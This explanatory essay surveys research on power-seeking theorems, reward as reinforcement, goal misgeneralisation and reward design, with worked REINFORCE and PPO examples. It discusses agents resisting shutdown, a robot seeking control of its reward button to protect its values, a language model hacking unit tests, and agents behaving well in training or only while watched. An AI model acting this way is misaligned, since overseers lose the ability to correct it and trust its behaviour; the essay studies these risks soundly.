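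The theorems generalise this count. For any reward function, one can list every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every such list, at least as many entries favour it as favour the alternative. This holds if the options the action leaves open include a relabelled copy of those the alternative leaves open, and the agent can't reach either set of states another way. A looser condition is enough if the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, and most reward functions then favour avoiding a state that the agent can never leave. In Pac-Man, staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's score.

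Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V* is the return of the best policy from s, and E averages over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

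An optimal policy can resist shutdown without a survival instinct, even if the designer never thought about shutdown when writing the reward. The proofs assume a finite environment that the agent observes fully, a reward that depends only on the state, and an exactly optimal policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards at random. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

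### What the count leaves out

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems show little about what any given agent will do. Suppose an agent values being switched off at 3 and no other state above 2. It will switch itself off, even though it would choose a different state under many other assignments of the same values to states.

He also imagines replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it might count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of everything the agent could do outside, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then make agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. This presumably wouldn't work, because a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about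 equally. But then the number of states is also weak evidence about whether an agent would avoid ordinary shutdown.

The second reading seems more plausible. Real rewards usually depend on a few features of a state, such as which items the agent holds, so reassigning rewards state by state produces many functions that nobody would write. Counting over features instead could give a different result.

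Thorstad also distinguishes between power being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it in ways that are catastrophic for people. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Whether an artificial agent would have similar scruples depends on its training, which the theorems don't model. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that in many situations no option clearly gives more power than the others, so a general tendency to pursue power can't be used to predict what an agent will do. The tendency is probably more predictive, according to the paper, where agents have a chance at near-absolute power.

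### Rewards the agent never finds

The assumption of exact optimality can be partly relaxed. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces it with retargetability, which roughly means that changing which outcomes get which rewards can change the outcome the agent brings about. Optimisers have this property, but so do much cruder procedures. For example, a Pac-Man agent could have a setting from 1 to 6 and walk into a ghost at 1 but avoid it at every other number. This agent optimises nothing, but it survives under five of the six settings. An agent that walks into the ghost at every setting isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

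A training method is retargetable only as far as it explores. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many traps and very sparse rewards, the learning algorithm DQN doesn't get out of the first room, so a reward for a sword three rooms away can't affect what it learns, however large the reward is. An algorithm that can explore those rooms will leave to get the sword if the sword is worth more than the key in the first room. If some reward makes it stay, swapping the values of the key and the sword will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to explore better, which would make them more retargetable and strengthen their tendency to seek power.

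Whether the first view holds therefore depends on the learning trajectory. DQN and a better explorer can have the same reward function and optimal policy, but the distant sword affects only the better explorer.

### Reward as reinforcement

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we shouldn't think of reward as a goal at all. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He doesn't expect deep reinforcement learning to produce agents that care mainly about reward in this sense.

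His main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions led to it, perhaps including "the pizza shop is nearby" and the routine for taking out a wallet. If the person was instead thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward strengthens that thought, and the person comes to care a little more about reward. The same action and reward can therefore produce different motives, depending on what the person was thinking.

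Suppose a human presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's habits of recognising, picking up and binning trash. The robot may later work out what the button does, but it has never been rewarded for acting on thoughts about the button. Turner argues that the robot would then have a reason not to press it. Pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing, and a robot that cares about putting trash away can foresee that it would then put less away.

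This doesn't mean the robot is safe. A footnote quotes another researcher, Quintin Pope, who points out that the robot would probably want control of the button so that nobody could change its values. The robot would then be seeking power without seeking reward.

Turner argues that training selects equally for high reward and for anything that always accompanies it. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in the environment, training also favours agents that go to red objects. This is his reply to the common objection that training selects agents that get high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but most people don't organise their lives around maximising it.

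Some learning algorithms guarantee an optimal policy, but only under conditions that a real agent can't meet, such as trying every action in every situation. Turner notes that a robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself. People likewise don't take every drug that would be rewarding, because their learning doesn't force them to.

In a 2023 note, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and don't plan with a model of the world. He thinks the main lessons carry over to agents that do plan, but says the algorithm could affect which values form. The essay doesn't analyse training that starts from a pretrained language model. In an earlier correction, Turner withdrew the general claim that policy gradients reinforce the computations that came before a reward. Policy gradients make certain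 actions more likely in certain situations, and how this changes an agent's motives is a separate question.

### A button worth ten times the task

A small calculation shows how both views can be right about the same agent. Suppose the robot gets 1 for putting trash away, 0 for doing nothing and 10 for pressing its own reward button. At first it puts trash away in half its attempts and presses the button once in 10,000. Each action has a preference score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. After each attempt, REINFORCE raises the score of the action taken by

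0.1 × (reward − average reward) × (1 − the action's probability),

and changes each other action's score by −0.1 × (reward − average reward) × that action's probability.

The optimal policy is to press the button every time. But after about 550 attempts, the robot typically puts trash away 99% of the time and presses the button only once in 50,000 attempts. Learning to put trash away has made it less likely to press the button, even though the button gives more reward. The robot has about a 3% chance of pressing the button at all in its first 1,000 attempts.

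If training continues for 500,000 attempts, the chance that the robot presses the button at least once rises to nearly half, and over 50 million attempts a press is almost certain. Each of the first two presses makes the next one about six times as likely, and within about ten presses the button becomes the robot's usual choice. With the same reward function, the robot will therefore probably put trash away if the run is short and press the button if it is very long.

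Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand what pressing it would do. This protects against accidental presses, but it wouldn't be enough for a robot that chooses plans by their predicted reward, because that robot could decide to press the button without ever having tried it.

### Replies to Turner

According to Turner, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, disagrees with the essay and presented reward maximisation in a talk as what trained agents do by default. Turner says Bengio later seemed to back down, but in a way that didn't fit his slides and left Turner unsure of his overall position. A commenter suggested that Turner and Bengio were talking about different things, since a training procedure can search for a high-reward policy without the policy itself seeking reward. Turner replied that Bengio had made claims about how trained agents behave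 outside their training situations, which is where the two readings differ.

Olli Järviniemi praised the essay in a review, withdrew his endorsement, and later restored it with a clarification. He thinks the essay is right that we can't assume reward maximisation by definition, but he also thinks some forms of reward-seeking are very likely and that nothing in the essay rules them out. His example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model that hacked unit tests.

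Tampering with tests doesn't settle the dispute, because a model that does it may be aiming for reward, aiming to make the tests pass, or acting on a habit that training strengthened without any such aim. During training, passing the tests and getting the reward always go together. After training, the model usually gets no reward, so an evaluation shows what it does but not which updates caused it. A better experiment would separate the possible aims, for example by letting the model choose between passing tests that don't count and failing tests that do. The result would still describe only the finished model. To learn how it got that way, researchers would have to compare models from different stages of training, or train several models while changing one thing at a time.

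*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a case in which the training record would be misleading too. An agent with harmful long-term goals might behave well during training because it expects supervisors to penalise anything else. The high reward it gets then strengthens those harmful goals, since they led it to behave well. During training, this agent would look just like one trying to maximise reward for its own sake, even though its goals are different.

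### The same reward, different goals

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. In another of their experiments, which Thorstad describes, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. In a similar case by Rohin Shah and colleagues, an agent learned to chop trees as fast as possible where trees were abundant, then cleared the forest in a new environment.

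The coin experiment is difficult to explain on the first view because the reward was correct. In the changed levels, the optimal policy was to go to the coin, but the agent ran to the end instead. More training on the original levels wouldn't have corrected this, because running to the end was already optimal in all of them. The designers needed training levels in which the coin was somewhere other than the end.

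A few such levels might not be enough. Suppose the coin is elsewhere in one level out of 100, and an agent that always runs to the end misses it there. That agent still succeeds in 99% of levels, so an agent that looks for the coin earns only 0.01 more per level on average. The optimal policy is now the intended one, but the reward gives the agent little incentive to learn it.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) use CoinRun to connect the two views. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals under which an agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In CoinRun, this set includes reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. They assume the agent ends up with a random goal from this set, and then faces an entirely new situation in which it can shut down or carry on.

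Training didn't determine how much the agent values the new states, so we can swap those values without changing how it behaved in training. If a goal favours shutdown but the agent could instead keep returning to some other state, swapping the values of that state and shutdown gives a goal that favours carrying on. With n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has at least n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour carrying on, which is at least 90% when there are nine states.

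This result also assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. With a discount factor of 0.9, shutting down for a reward of 1 is worth 0.9, while staying in a room that gives 0.2 per step is worth 1.8. If the room gives −0.2 per step instead, staying is worth −1.8, and the agent would rather shut down even for a reward of −1. Krakovna and Kramar state these assumptions, along with a high discount factor and a randomly chosen goal. The random choice is perhaps the least realistic, since the goal an agent learns depends on what its network learns most easily and on the order of its experience.

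Turner has since moved toward a similar view. He later wrote that critics were right to call thinking about optimal policies misguided, and that he now interprets the power-seeking theorems as being about the goals inside a planning agent, not about optimal policies for a reward function.

Thorstad doubts that goal misgeneralisation will be severe in more capable systems. The known examples mostly involve simple agents, and he argues that a language model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge wouldn't confuse collecting keys with opening chests. He also told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the right answer when asked, but it is weaker evidence about what a model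 would do after long training on a reward that favoured something else. His argument about the breadth of training is stronger, because each situation in which two goals lead to different rewards gives training a chance to rule one out.

### Rewards that rank everything correctly

Two reward functions can agree about which answers are better and still train a model at very different speeds. Suppose a model produces only two answers to a question, with probabilities p and 1 − p. The average REINFORCE update to the score of the first answer is then proportional to

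p × (1 − p) × (reward of the first − reward of the second).

The update is small if the policy almost never produces one of the answers, or if the two rewards are nearly equal. The same reasoning explains the earlier result that a policy learns slowly when the reward model's scores barely vary across the policy's replies.

The best reward for training therefore depends on the learner. In this example, both reward models rank three replies correctly, A above B above C.

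| Reply | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

A policy that produces A and B equally often learns 99 times as fast from reward model 1, because that model puts a gap of 0.99 between the two replies and reward model 2 puts a gap of only 0.01. A weaker policy that produces B and C equally often learns 99 times as fast from reward model 2. Neither the ranking nor the optimal policy shows which reward model to use. Methods such as GRPO, which divide rewards by their spread within a group, remove much of this difference when the scores are exact, but they also amplify the noise when the scores are noisy.

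A reward contains no information if a coin toss decides whether each answer gets 1 or 0. Every policy then has the same expected return, so every policy is optimal, and the average update in the formula is 0. Yet training might still change the model in a consistent direction because of how the algorithm works.

PPO, for instance, limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. With a typical setting, a good reward has no further effect once a word's probability reaches 1.2 times its old value, and a bad reward has none once it falls below 0.8 times. For a word with a probability of 10%, the limits are 12% and 8%. For a word at 90%, the lower limit is 72%, but the upper limit would be 108%, which is impossible to reach. The limits therefore restrict decreases in the probability of very likely words, but not increases. Over many coin-toss rewards, this should favour what the model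 already tends to write.

A model with good habits could therefore improve under a random reward, while a model with bad ones might not. This makes improvement after training poor evidence that the model learned anything about the task from the reward. Researchers can check by repeating the training with random rewards, preferably on models from different developers, since their habits differ. They also need to confirm that the test questions weren't in the models' earlier training data, because a model already trained on the answers may need only a little more training to repeat them.

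### What stronger optimisation does

The evidence that reward properties matter through the optimal policy comes mainly from optimising flawed rewards harder, as in the over-optimisation experiments and the traffic simulation where large networks learned to block the ramp. A designer who had worked out the optimal policy for the traffic reward would have predicted that the large networks would fail, but not that the small ones would succeed.

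The optimal policy was less informative in other cases. Some of the other flawed rewards in that study did no harm. On the hidden-path task, a tiny penalty stopped all learning without changing the optimal policy, so that policy would not have predicted the failure.

Sorg's distinction between the reward used to judge an agent and the reward used to guide it explains both kinds of result. A designer needs to examine the optimal policy for the first role and the learner's weaknesses for the second. Problems arise when one function has both roles and the designer checks it for only one.

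### Exploration, time and capability

The optimal policy is a good guide to what an agent will learn when the agent can reach that policy from where it starts. This is most likely in small environments, where the agent tries every action many times, and in long training runs, where it eventually tries even rare actions. It also helps if each small step towards the optimum earns slightly more reward than the last. The coding model in the MONA experiment could drift towards trivial tests in this way, because each easier test made the program more likely to succeed.

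The learning trajectory matters more when training is short, when the agent rarely tries the higher-reward behaviour, or when that behaviour is rewarded only after several rare steps have all occurred. It also matters more when the agent will face situations unlike those in training. The optimal policy includes the behaviour the reward function would favour in those situations, but the agent never received reward for it during training.

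Greater capability could make the optimal policy more or less relevant. A capable agent may find a loophole by reasoning about how the scorer works, without stumbling on it first, and a language model may start with some probability of cheating because its training text describes people who cheat. Both would make the optimum more relevant. But if a capable agent has already acquired other goals, it may avoid behaviour that would change them, as Turner expects of the trash robot, or behave well only while people are watching. The reward's optimum would then be a poor guide to what the agent does later.

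Turner's conclusion that designers should stop looking for rewards that are safe to maximise therefore seems too strong. Training may never reach a dangerous optimum, but more training might push the system towards it. Turner himself once argued that if a system would be unsafe at the optimum, anyone who relies on it being safe under realistic training needs a strong explanation of why it would be. That still seems reasonable, though such explanations may be available more often than he then thought. For the trash robot, the explanation would be an estimate of how rarely the robot presses the button and how long training will last. For a language model with thousands of possible loopholes, no one can make such an estimate with much confidence.

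### Fitting desires too closely or too loosely

Even a designer who could control how close an agent gets to the optimum would face a dilemma. Byrnes describes it for agents that plan with a learned value function, which training keeps adjusting to match the reward. He compares this adjustment to sculpting the agent's desires.

If training continues for too long, an agent's desires fit the reward too closely, including its mistakes. If the reward includes human approval, the agent then wants that approval however it can get it, even by force. Adjusting the desires for less time could prevent this, but they would then fit the reward only roughly, and their content would depend on which experiences came first. They might also extend to new situations in ways nobody intended. A robot that stopped learning early might never have found the reward button, but it might also have learned that anything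 on the floor is trash, including a child's toys.

Byrnes thinks stopping all updates at a fixed time is too crude. He suggests stopping only some of them, or only in some situations. He again draws on human compassion, whose detector stops updating when nobody else is present. The reward can then keep shaping other desires while leaving compassion intact. He offers this as a way to think about the problem and says he has no neat solution.

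Choosing which updates to stop requires knowing where the reward is wrong. With the trash robot, the designer would need to stop updates that change how it responds to the button but keep those that correct its idea of trash. A designer who knew this could instead have moved the button out of reach. The choice is harder when nobody has found the reward's errors yet. More training may teach the agent to exploit those errors, but stopping may leave it with mistakes that more training would have corrected.
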